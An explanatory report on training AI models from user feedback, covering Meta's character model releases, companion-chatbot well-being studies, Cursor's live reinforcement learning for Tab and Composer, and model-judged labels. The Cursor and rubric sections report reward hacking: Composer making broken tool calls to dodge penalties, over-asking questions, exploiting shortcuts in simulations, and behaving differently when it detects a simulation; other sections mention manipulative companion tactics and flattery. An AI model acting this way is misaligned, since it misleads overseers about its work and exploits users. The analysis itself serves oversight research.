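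These conversations need to be recent. In an A/B test of two models that differed only in their training prompts, the one trained on the latest version's conversations had 10.6% more depth than the one trained on older versions' conversations. But recent logs also contain the deployed model's habits. In one experiment, Meta removed all emojis from the reward model's input so that it couldn't reward them. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the chat model was copying the style of earlier turns. Meta now cleans the prompts as well.

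Before a release, Meta evaluates the model offline with public tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, and with its own measures of refusals, preachiness and formatting. It also calculates a win rate, the share of prompts on which a reward model rates the new version's answer above the old one's. Until the launch, human annotators also compared versions side by side, and they preferred each new version to the previous one only 50.2% to 52.5% of the time. For the later versions, Nie and colleagues report only the win rates from reward models, which were closely related to the reward used in training.

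Versions that also pass automated safety checks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke unsafe behaviour, can go into a seven-day A/B test. Typically, 10% of traffic goes to the new version and 10% to the current one. After release, users' conversations with the new version provide data for the next cycle.

### What eight releases achieved

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions deployed after the launch beat the baseline. The largest gains, 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, came from different versions. The changes below are percentages with approximate 95% margins, and the last two columns give the pointwise reward model's win rates.

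| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4 ± 1.3 | +3.5 ± 4.4 | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.7 ± 1.0 | +1.4 ± 4.5 | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.1 ± 1.2 | +3.8 ± 3.5 | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.5 ± 1.0 | +18.2 ± 2.5 | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05 ± 0.4 | −2.9 ± 2.7 | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1 ± 0.6 | +19.4 ± 2.3 | 58.8% | 57.3% |
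| V14 | +8.8 ± 2.4 | +11.2 ± 3.9 | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4 ± 0.5 | +5.0 ± 1.0 | 55.7% | 50.3% |

According to the introduction, all seven improved on both measures, but V8's breadth fell slightly, so only six did. Four (V10, V11, V13 and V14) improved on both by more than chance would explain. These results are still strong evidence that Meta could raise engagement, and V11 and V13 gained far more depth than the margins of error.

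Some of the gains came from images rather than better conversation. V9 introduced images on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version, about as much as V9's whole gain. V10 began sending images unasked, which Nie and colleagues call the main source of its improvement.

Between V2 and V7, before the public launch, scores rose from 59.2% to 84.8% on IFEval, a public test of how well models follow instructions that a program can check. Scores then stayed between 81% and 87%, so the cycles with public users contributed little to instruction following. The ordinary Llama model of the same size scored 87.5%. V7 also did worse than that model in mathematics and coding, with 50.5% against 68.0% on one difficult mathematics test.

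The steerability results are closer to what character creators would notice. In conversations where testers provoked the characters, a judging model flagged instruction violations in 26.6% of V2's answers and 5.8% of V8's. In a broader set of conversations, the rate fell from about 27% to 16% across all versions.

### V12, the version that scored too well

V12, released in November 2024, had the highest win rate of any version on user traffic, yet users who talked to it engaged 2.9% less. Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had overfitted V12 to the reward model. Training had pushed it toward answers unlike those the annotators had judged, and the reward model's scores for such answers were unreliable.

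The offline evaluation already contained a sign of the engagement loss that the A/B test revealed. V12 won 70.7% of comparisons against V11 on user traffic but only 43.7% on internal traffic. The pairwise model would not have stopped V12, since it also rated V12 higher on user traffic, at 66.8%. Nie and colleagues mention excessive emojis as another symptom, although their appendix shows only a slight rise from V11 to V12.

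Meta now treats an unusually high win rate, or a wide gap between the win rates on the two kinds of traffic, as a warning. It capped the win rate at 65%, with 60% as the ideal. Nie and colleagues write that V13 to V15 kept to this limit, but they report 68.1% for V14 on user traffic, and V14 brought the largest gain in breadth. V11 had also exceeded 65% and done well. The gap between the two win rates fits the results better, because it was 27 points for V12 and no more than 11 for any other version. Neither rule has much evidence behind it, since there has been only one failure.

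They also cite V12 as a reason to keep user signals out of reinforcement learning. This suggests V12 used those signals more directly, though they don't say so.

### More engagement and users' welfare

V12 failed because the reward stopped predicting engagement. But even for the successful versions, breadth and depth measure use, and, as with ChatGPT, more use doesn't mean that people are better off.

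Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested this on the same Llama model that Meta's characters use. They adjusted the model's internal numbers to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship, for instance by expressing feelings or showing personal interest. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions, which they talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

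In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the lead had shrunk to four points. If the decline was steady, the lead would still have been between nine and ten points after the first week, so a seven-day A/B test would measure most of the initial appeal and little of the decline. Participants with the relationship-seeking versions also showed more attachment. They were sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate one additional such case for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one, and one for every 11 if they also talked about personal matters.

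The warmer versions had no measurable effect on emotional or social health after four weeks. Talking about personal matters instead of politics was associated with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations. The participants came from the general population and were assigned a chatbot, so the results may understate the effect on people who seek one out because they are lonely.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed users and found that using chatbots for companionship was associated with lower well-being, especially when the use was intensive. As with ChatGPT's heaviest users, lower well-being may be a cause or a result of that use. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users over time and linked sustained companionship use to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being. Intensive use at the start predicted more companionship use later,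 but initial companionship use did not predict more intensive use. This matters for Meta because depth measures how intensively people use its chatbots, though a follow-up study without random assignment can't establish the cause.

The two user signals that Meta kept also have problems. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that a user might adopt false beliefs or hand over personal decisions. Even the most common type of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in the feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe signs received more thumbs-up than average. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes tactics that companion apps use when someone says goodbye, such as suggesting that leaving will hurt the chatbot or ignoring the farewell. The other signal,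 p(continue), would favour these tactics because it counts any reply that keeps the user writing for another ten minutes as a success, though there is no evidence that Meta's characters learned them.

Nie and colleagues don't discuss this objection directly. They describe the product as serving entertainment, social connection and well-being, and point to two safeguards. The first is a set of safety filters that check new characters, user messages, answers and training data. People review doubtful cases, and a character that fails any required rule can't go online. The second is a separate measure of steerability, so that engagement isn't the model's only goal.

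Neither safeguard measures well-being. A steerable character follows its creator's description, so a jealous answer counts as correct if the description calls for a jealous partner. Filters block only what a company's rules forbid. The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors* reports that an internal document, disclosed in 2025, had allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic or "sensual" conversations with minors. Meta then tightened its rules. In January 2026, a week before a trial over its apps' harms to children, it announced that teenagers would lose access to the characters until a revised version was ready, according to The Independent's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters*. Filters also check single messages or conversations, while dependence can develop over many conversations that are each harmless.

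Meta could measure users' welfare with its existing A/B testing tools. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) used questionnaires on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and compulsive use. Meta could give these to some users of each version in an A/B test that runs for a month or more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, it would need about 4,400 completed questionnaires per version, which is feasible for a service with millions of users.

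## Cursor: retraining a coding model on user behaviour every few hours

Meta tested new versions of its character model on users for a week. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI models, can collect user signals, retrain a model on them and release the result within hours. It first did this with Tab, a small model that predicts a programmer's next edit, and then with Composer, a much larger model that carries out whole tasks.

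### Tab: when to show a suggestion

Tab can show a suggestion whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, and the user accepts it by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Every suggestion gets a judgement, since the user either accepts it or doesn't, whereas chatbot users rarely leave ratings.

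Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. GitHub Copilot, a competing tool, handled this in 2022 with a separate small model. It scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself with a reward. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

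0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The average reward is positive only if *p* is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15 and is worth showing, while one with a 10% chance has an average reward of −0.15. Cursor can choose a different threshold *t* by setting the reward to 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection. The real reward also accounts for the length of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping to another place in the code.

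The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the benefit was mostly fewer interruptions. For example, if they had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions and rejected 70, they would now see 79, accept 30 and reject 49.

### Why the data must come from the current model

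Tab's training method is called a policy gradient. Each update to the model's internal numbers is an average over many actions:

average of [reward × ∇ log π(action | situation)],

where π is the probability that the model gives to the action, and ∇ marks the change to the internal numbers that raises that probability's logarithm fastest. The average points toward higher reward only if the actions come from the model being trained.

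Suppose users reject most long suggestions, and an update teaches the model to show only the best of them. Long suggestions still look bad on average in the old data, so a second update on that data would also suppress the ones users now accept. Cursor has to release the new model to get new data. Releasing a version of Tab and collecting the data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

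Composer reads and edits files, searches the code and runs commands to complete a request. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding sessions. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor's research team built the second version from Kimi K2.5, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot. The team trained it further on code, then used reinforcement learning on tasks that imitate real use of the editor.

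In March 2026, Cursor described an additional training stage that uses real sessions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer fairly well, but not the programmer. Each cycle begins with billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor's software converts users' responses into rewards, and training adjusts all of the model's internal numbers. Cursor then evaluates the new version offline and releases it if the results are not significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, which is possible because users usually respond within an hour of an edit.

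Live training needs a lot of data because its rewards are noisy. Dmytro Dzhulgakov works at Fireworks, which runs the model for Cursor during training. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, he explains that training in simulation can compare 16 or 128 attempts at the same task. A live session provides only one attempt, so a bad reward may only mean that the task was hard. A strange answer also reaches a real user. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says live training can only improve a model that is already good, because people won't use a bad one or give feedback on it.

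Cassano describes the user signals only as signs that someone was happy or sad about an output. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe two measures Cursor uses in A/B tests of its harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. One is the share of the model's code changes that remain in the user's files after fixed intervals. For the other, a language model reads the user's replies and judges whether the user was satisfied. The reward for Composer may use similar measures, but the only part Jackson and colleagues specify depends on the edits the model makes.

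### What the A/B results can tell

Cursor A/B tested the method on Composer 1.5 with users of Auto, a setting in which Cursor chooses the model. Edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't report the starting rates, the margins of error, how many people took part, how long the test ran or how many training cycles separated the two versions.

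A standard rule gives the number of users needed in each group to detect a change in a rate:

n ≈ 16p(1 − p) / δ²,

where *p* is the average of the two rates and δ is the difference between them. The measured difference varies by chance with a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n). For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, δ must be about 2.8 times this error. Solving for *n* gives a factor of 2 × 2.8², or about 16.

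| Change in the rate | Users needed per group |
|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 1,600 |
| 50% to 51% | 40,000 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,400 |
| 1 to 2 in 1,000 | 24,000 |
| 1 to 2 in 10,000 | 240,000 |

Cursor would need a large test to detect a 3.13% relative fall in dissatisfied messages. If 10% of users originally sent one, the rate would fall to 9.7%, and detecting that would take about 145,000 users per group. If 70% of edits originally remained in the code, the reported increase would bring that to 71.6%, and detecting it would take about 13,000 independent edits per group. Cursor may have had that much data, but readers can't check whether the improvements exceed chance.

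The rule also limits what Cursor can learn within one cycle. If an average session uses 100,000 tokens, five billion tokens cover 50,000 sessions, or 25,000 for each of two versions. Even if every session had a different user, Cursor could reliably detect only changes of about 1.3 percentage points or more in a rate near 50%. It would need nearly ten cycles, or two days, to detect a harm doubling from 1 to 2 in 10,000, and by then it could have replaced the version several times.

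A gradual decline is even harder to detect. If each new version lowered a success rate near 50% by 0.2 percentage points, detecting the difference between one version and the next would take a million users per group. After 25 versions, or just over five days, the rate would have fallen by five points. Cursor could detect that drop with about 1,600 users per group if it had kept some users on the original version. Jackson and colleagues don't mention keeping such a group.

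Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, where there would be much less data. With 250 programmers on each version, a test could reliably detect a change in a rate near 50% only if the change were at least about 13 percentage points.

Testing on more users doesn't reveal harm that appears only after the test, as with ChatGPT's flattery. A cycle can quickly show that a new version is slower, breaks its tools or writes code that users immediately undo. But a security hole may go unnoticed for months, and code that is hard to maintain becomes a problem only when someone has to change it.

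### Two ways around a bad score

Tab's reward is zero when the model shows no suggestion, so that it withholds suggestions that would probably fail. Composer's reward accidentally allowed something similar in two places.

The first involved tool calls, the instructions with which Composer reads a file or runs a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples with an invalid call. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure −1. On a task that Composer completes 20% of the time, a genuine attempt earns −0.6 on average, while an attempt with a broken call is discarded and receives no penalty. Training then makes genuine attempts less likely, and because the probabilities of all actions must sum to 1, broken calls become more likely. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping these examples and counting them as bad outcomes. Jackson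 and colleagues don't explain how the company discovered the problem.

The second involved clarifying questions. A bad edit lowered the reward, but Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, and Cursor also wanted to discourage unnecessary edits. But the reward never discouraged further questions, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate, though Jackson and colleagues don't describe the new formula. At Meta, training on hearts had the opposite effect and roughly halved the number of follow-up questions.

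### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because a model can exploit any flaw in how the company collects data and turns it into rewards. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with, because real users are trying to finish their work and won't be satisfied with a trick, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score. Each attempted hack therefore reveals a bug in the training system. Cassano adds that a model sometimes detects that it is in a simulation and uses tricks there that it doesn't use in the real product.

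The two hacks provide little support for this argument. Users probably disliked the failures caused by broken tool calls, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so their reactions had no effect on training. In the other case, staff noticed a falling rate in the monitoring data. A user who receives one reasonable question can't tell that the model has begun asking questions too often.

Monitoring can also expose cheating in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes tasks in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one, it recovered the deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled a Java program to reconstruct an interface. Cursor found both shortcuts with AI monitoring tools. One advantage of training on real work is that such shortcuts may be legitimate solutions, since a user who had lost the original code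 might welcome either one.

Jackson and colleagues also say that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. But users can want something that is bad for them, as when ChatGPT's users rewarded flattery. A programmer might also prefer a model that approves a poor design. Cursor's measures would also miss many faults that users don't notice. Heule and Katz treat a user moving on to the next feature as strong evidence that the model did its job, and a user pasting in an error report as reliable evidence that it didn't. If Composer hides an error message without fixing the cause, the program appears to work and the user moves on. The faulty code also stays in the files, so it counts as a successful edit. No published evidence shows that Composer learned to do this, but live training would reward it.

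Real users are therefore a good check on faults they notice quickly and dislike, provided Cursor records their reactions correctly. For other faults, someone has to inspect the code independently of what the user did.

### Human checks at five versions a day

Jackson and colleagues do not mention a human approving each new version. Before a release, Cursor relies on offline evaluations, including its own test, CursorBench. The tasks come from its engineers' coding sessions, and a typical one requires changing 181 lines. AI agents grade the solutions. Jain (2026) writes in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that experiments on live traffic catch problems that offline tests miss, such as code that looks correct to a grader but feels worse to the programmer. Such a problem could pass the offline tests and reach users before Cursor detects it.

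An offline test also becomes less reliable if its material gets into the training data. This happened with Grok 4.5, a model that Cursor trained with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that Cursor accidentally included an old copy of its code in the training data, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor left the CursorBench score out of the announcement and removed the code from the data for future models.

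Careful human review of every version would be difficult at this speed. Twenty reviewers working a combined 120 hours a day would have about 25 hours for each of the day's roughly five versions. If a coding session takes 15 minutes to review, they could read 100 sessions per version. The chance that none of those sessions contains a particular fault is 37% if the fault affects 1% of sessions, and 99% if it affects 1 in 10,000. Cursor could complete five cycles in about a day, while five cycles took about ten weeks at Keeta, where a person approved each release.

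People still supervise the process by choosing the measures, watching for unusual changes and fixing the reward. This can work well for a fault that shows up in a rate they already track, and the short cycle lets them release a correction the same day. Cursor also has automatic alerts for unusual increases in tool errors. But if a fault has built up over dozens of versions, staff have to find out when it began before they know which version to restore.

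The *Composer 2 Technical Report* lists further evaluations that could catch some behaviour problems, including how the model handles ambiguous requests and whether it leaves the code alone when the user only asked a question. The report doesn't specify whether Cursor runs these evaluations before every live release. The announcements of Composer 2.5 and Grok 4.5 don't mention real-time training or report its effect on users, so the published A/B results are still for Composer 1.5.

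The cycle may become slower as models take on longer tasks. Cassano said Cursor was trying to shorten the cycle while working out the right settings, but would later have to lengthen it. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. Cursor has since trained Grok 4.7, a model made with SpaceXAI, with more emphasis on problems that take many hours. A five-hour cycle would often end before such a task was complete. A longer cycle would give people more time to examine each version, but they would have much more code to read in each session.

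## Synthetic feedback: models judging models, and when to ask a person

AI agents grade the solutions in Cursor's offline test, and at Keeta a model writes up suspected faults in customer conversations. Both companies would otherwise have to pay people for this work. Human labels cost more and take longer than model labels, and annotators often disagree.

### The raters' working conditions

Technology companies often hire raters through contractors. The Nation (2025) reports that GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, employed about 1,400 raters under a contract with Google. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes a Guardian report based on interviews with ten of Google's AI trainers, who complained of ever tighter deadlines. One GlobalLogic rater's time limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate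 about 500 words per response, sometimes more. Reading 500 words takes about two minutes, so the cut more than halved her time for checking.

Pay fell too. Experienced full-time raters at first earned $28 to $32 an hour, while GlobalLogic paid later recruits from outside contractors $18 to $22, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, which relays Wired's reporting. A 30-minute task at $30 an hour costs $15 in wages, compared with $5 for a 15-minute task at $20 an hour. Hundreds of the workers lost their jobs in early 2025.

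Fortune (2025) reported a complaint that the company had illegally silenced workers who discussed their pay and conditions. The research organisation SOMO describes a January 2026 strike at Covalen in Dublin, which provides AI training and other services for Meta. These accounts come largely from workers and unions and don't measure label quality. But a rater with half the time to check facts will probably miss more errors.

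Even careful raters disagree. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), two graduate-level language researchers compared 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed, and gave the same verdict on 66.5% of the pairs.

### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic replaced some human labels with a model's. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and the assistant had learned to be evasive. Correcting this with human feedback would have required new labels. The researchers instead wrote 16 plain-language principles, which they called a constitution, and had a model apply them.

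In the first stage, the researchers gave harmful requests, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi, to a model trained only to be helpful. After it answered, they asked it to identify what was harmful in its answer, then to rewrite the answer accordingly. The model went through four rounds of critique and revision for each request, with a randomly chosen principle each time. The researchers then trained a fresh model on the rewritten answers, together with ordinary helpful ones. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers.

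In the second stage, the new model writes two answers to each request. A feedback model compares them using one principle, such as preferring what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say. It labels the pair with probabilities, such as 0.7 for the first answer and 0.3 for the second, to preserve its uncertainty. Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on 182,831 of these labels about harm and 135,296 human labels about helpfulness, which were about 43% of the total.

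Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than equally helpful earlier versions trained on human labels. However, the comparison favoured the new method because these crowdworkers were told to prefer answers that explained a refusal, whereas the earlier human labels had favoured evasive ones. Part of the gain probably came from the changed instructions rather than from using a model to label. Written principles make such a change easy, since the developer can edit a sentence and have the model label everything again.

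With too much training, the assistant became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues reduced these problems by rewording the principles and using many of them. When the feedback model reasoned before answering, they also limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%, because the reasoning pushed them close to 0% or 100% for every choice.

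### A direct comparison with human labels

Anthropic's experiment did not isolate the effect of who made the labels. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) tested this effect at Google on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers and giving harmless ones. The researchers trained one reward model on existing human preferences and another on preferences from PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model. They used each reward model to train a copy of the same small chat model, and human evaluators judged the results.

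| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the starting model's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Answers rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The small differences on the first two tasks could easily be due to chance, but the advantage on harmlessness was statistically significant. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Training on both kinds of label together did not improve on training on human labels alone.

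The AI labels were equally useful for training even though they often differed from the human ones. The two agreed on 78% of summary pairs, after the researchers had kept only pairs on which the human annotator was confident. An earlier estimate put agreement between human annotators at 73% to 77% in the same collection. Agreement between the AI and human labels fell to 62.7% when the judge was the smallest version of PaLM 2. The experiment used short texts and 2023 models, and the final evaluators were people reading the answers, so it provides little evidence about faults that readers overlook.

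### Rubrics as rewards

By 2025, developers were using model judges for much more than replacing annotators. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), about a family of reward models, describes giving judges nearly the same guideline as the human annotators and up to eight already labeled examples, so human work still shaped the machine labels. For more complex tasks, the developers later added judges that could search the web.

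Lambert describes a further step, in which models grade answers against rubrics during reinforcement learning. A rubric lists the criteria for one request, and the judging model decides separately whether the answer meets each one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) calls this a standard training method for tasks whose answers a program can't verify.

Suppose a user asks about a parent's sudden chest pain. The rubric gives 5 points for urging an emergency call, 3 for explaining what to do meanwhile and 2 for plain wording, and it deducts 4 for stating a diagnosis as certain. An answer that does all four things earns (5 + 3 + 2 − 4) / 10 = 0.6. If the judge misses the diagnosis, the reward rises to 1.0, and training encourages the chat model to state diagnoses as certain.

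*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise.

Random noise in a judge model's scores largely cancels over many comparisons, but if the judge has a consistent bias, a model trained on those scores can learn to raise them by producing more of whatever the bias favours. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an early case in which models added long evaluations of their own work to fool the judge.

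In *Rubric Dropout*, models trained on medical and science rubrics learned to satisfy the training judge without writing better answers, according to a stronger judge's grades. *Rubric Dropout* proposes removing a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that the model can't rely on exploiting any one criterion. Removing 30% to 50% worked best. However, the stronger judge was also a model, and the method can't help with a bias that affects every criterion.

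### Known faults of model judges

Models that judge answers tend to favour their own. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this with criteria that a program could check, such as whether an answer contained commas. When an answer had failed a criterion, judges could be over 50% more likely to pass it wrongly if it was their own. In a coding test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to make this error on its own answers as on others', though it was also the most accurate judge in that test, with 97% of its verdicts correct. On the simpler test of following instructions, the bias was statistically significant for only two of twelve judges.

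The effect can still be large enough to change a ranking. On HealthBench, a medical test with more subjective criteria, Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points out of 100. Criteria that deduct points, like the one about diagnosis above, were especially vulnerable.

Judges can also favour related models, so a company that uses its current model to judge the next version could reward answers for resembling the current model's. Because a judge may prefer its own family's answers for being better, Awuni and colleagues compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. In 9,312 comparisons by four families of older open models, support for a family's answers was 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points higher from a judge of the same family than from the other judges. *Play Favorites* (2025) found a family bias in GPT and Claude judges but none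 in Llama or Mistral, so a developer has to measure it for each judge.

The order of the answers had a bigger effect. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, whereas coin tosses would change it in 50%. The judges chose the first answer about 78% of the time. To deal with this, Lee and colleagues asked the judge twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. That doubles the number of judgments needed, and a pair with conflicting verdicts provides little information about which answer is better. Grading answers one at a time against a rubric avoids the order effect.

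Model judges, like human evaluators, may also prefer longer answers. Lee and colleagues found that both their training methods produced longer answers than the starting model. On a fourth dataset, which they left out of the main experiment, neither method showed a meaningful improvement once they corrected for length.

### Why more judges add little

If 200 annotators label 1,000 pairs each, one person's odd habit affects at most 1,000 labels. If one model labels all 200,000 pairs, a habit that affects 3% of them produces 6,000 wrong labels that all push training toward the same error.

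A panel of judges helps only as far as their errors differ. *SynthAVE* (2026), about labelling products for online shops, uses this formula for the number of independent votes in a panel:

independent votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. It is 0 if one judge's errors reveal nothing about another's and 1 if they all make the same errors. With 21 judge configurations and a correlation of 0.36, the formula gives 21 / (1 + 20 × 0.36), or about 2.6 votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would provide only 1 / 0.36, or about 2.8. Errors were more similar within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding a new family helps more than adding another version of the same model.

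Other panels give similar results. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected in the whole test. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were worth 3.5 independent ones. A developer who trusts every unanimous verdict will therefore accept some wrong labels.

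A model's errors overlap less with people's than with another model's. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters on tasks such as checking facts and spotting unsafe actions by AI agents. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini. By the formula above, a model and a human committee provide about 1.4 independent votes, and the two models about 1.25.

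### Deciding which items need a person

Routing uses a rule to send some items to people and leave the rest to a model. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, mainly at Microsoft, 2025) is a routing method that looks for labels that don't fit the pattern of the others.

GPT-4o first labels every pair of answers, and a reward model then learns from those labels. For each pair, the system calculates

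gap = score of the answer GPT-4o chose − score of the answer it rejected.

If the reward model scores the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected one −1.0, the gap is 3.0, and the label fits what the model learned from the other pairs. If the scores are 0.2 and 0.9, the gap is −0.7. The model has then scored the rejected answer higher even though the pair's label was in its training data, so the pair is probably difficult or the label is wrong.

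The system sorts all pairs by this gap and looks for sharp bends in the curve. It accepts labels with large positive gaps and reverses labels with very negative gaps, since those labels are probably wrong. People label pairs from the low end of the curve, starting next to the pairs whose labels the system reversed. Their labels count four times in the next round of training, and the system leaves out many of the doubtful machine labels. It then retrains the reward model and sorts the pairs again.

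Xu and colleagues ran this on a random quarter of each dataset. In each round, people labelled 4% of that quarter, or 1% of the whole dataset. On Anthropic's conversations about helpfulness and harm, human labels for 6% of all pairs raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. On Reddit summaries, 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The researchers then labelled the full datasets with the final reward models and trained chat models on those labels. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare the chat models' answers with those of a model without this training.

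| Source of the labels | Conversations: win rate | Summaries: win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with the same number of human labels at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| *RLTHF* | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

These results depend on an unusual definition of a human label. Xu and colleagues collected no new labels during the experiment. They trained a reward model on the labels already in the datasets, then reversed those that didn't match its predictions (25% for conversations and 20% for summaries). They regarded these as annotators' mistakes, and chat models trained on the reversed labels did perform better. But the reversals also made the "human" labels more consistent and easier for another reward model to learn. Real annotators would probably label the most difficult 6% less consistently.

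The rule fails if GPT-4o makes the same error throughout the data. The reward model then learns the error, the gap is large and positive, and the system accepts the wrong label. Xu and colleagues therefore have people check a sample of the accepted labels, under 0.1% of the data.

Shi and colleagues tested routing with real raters and got a less encouraging result. Committees of three raters were right on 62.5% of 3,957 items, and Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The raters were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of items, so a perfect router would have reached 78.0%. They tried rules such as asking people whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold. Across 260 combinations of data, confidence measure and rater group, the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 points less accurate than using only the better of the two sources.

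One reason is that a model's confidence poorly predicts its errors. Claude Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only 73% of the time. Another is that people often failed where the model failed. The committees were right on just 36.7% of the items that Claude Sonnet got wrong. *RLTHF* avoids this difficulty by treating the human label as correct.

When raters saw up to three of the model's suggested answers with reasons, their accuracy rose on the items the model got right but fell to 20.6% on those it got wrong. The comparison between groups was not a controlled experiment, but the pattern fits automation bias. A router should send people the item without the model's verdict.

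### What a 5% audit can measure

A router can't show how often the judge is wrong overall, because it sends people an unrepresentative selection. That takes a random sample. Suppose a judge labels 10,000 pairs a day, and people label a random 5%, or 500, without seeing its verdicts. At three minutes each, this takes 25 of the 120 hours that twenty reviewers have. They disagree with the judge on 40 pairs, or 8%. The approximate 95% margin is

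1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / 500) = 0.024,

so the disagreement rate for the whole day is probably between 5.6% and 10.4%. The margin depends on the number of audited labels rather than the percentage. A 5% sample of 1,000 labels contains only 50, which gives a margin of about 7.5 points.

Disagreement is not the same as error by the judge, since auditors make mistakes too. If the judge is wrong at rate *e* and the auditors at rate *a*, independently of each other, they disagree at rate

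d = e(1 − a) + a(1 − e), and therefore e = (d − a) / (1 − 2a).

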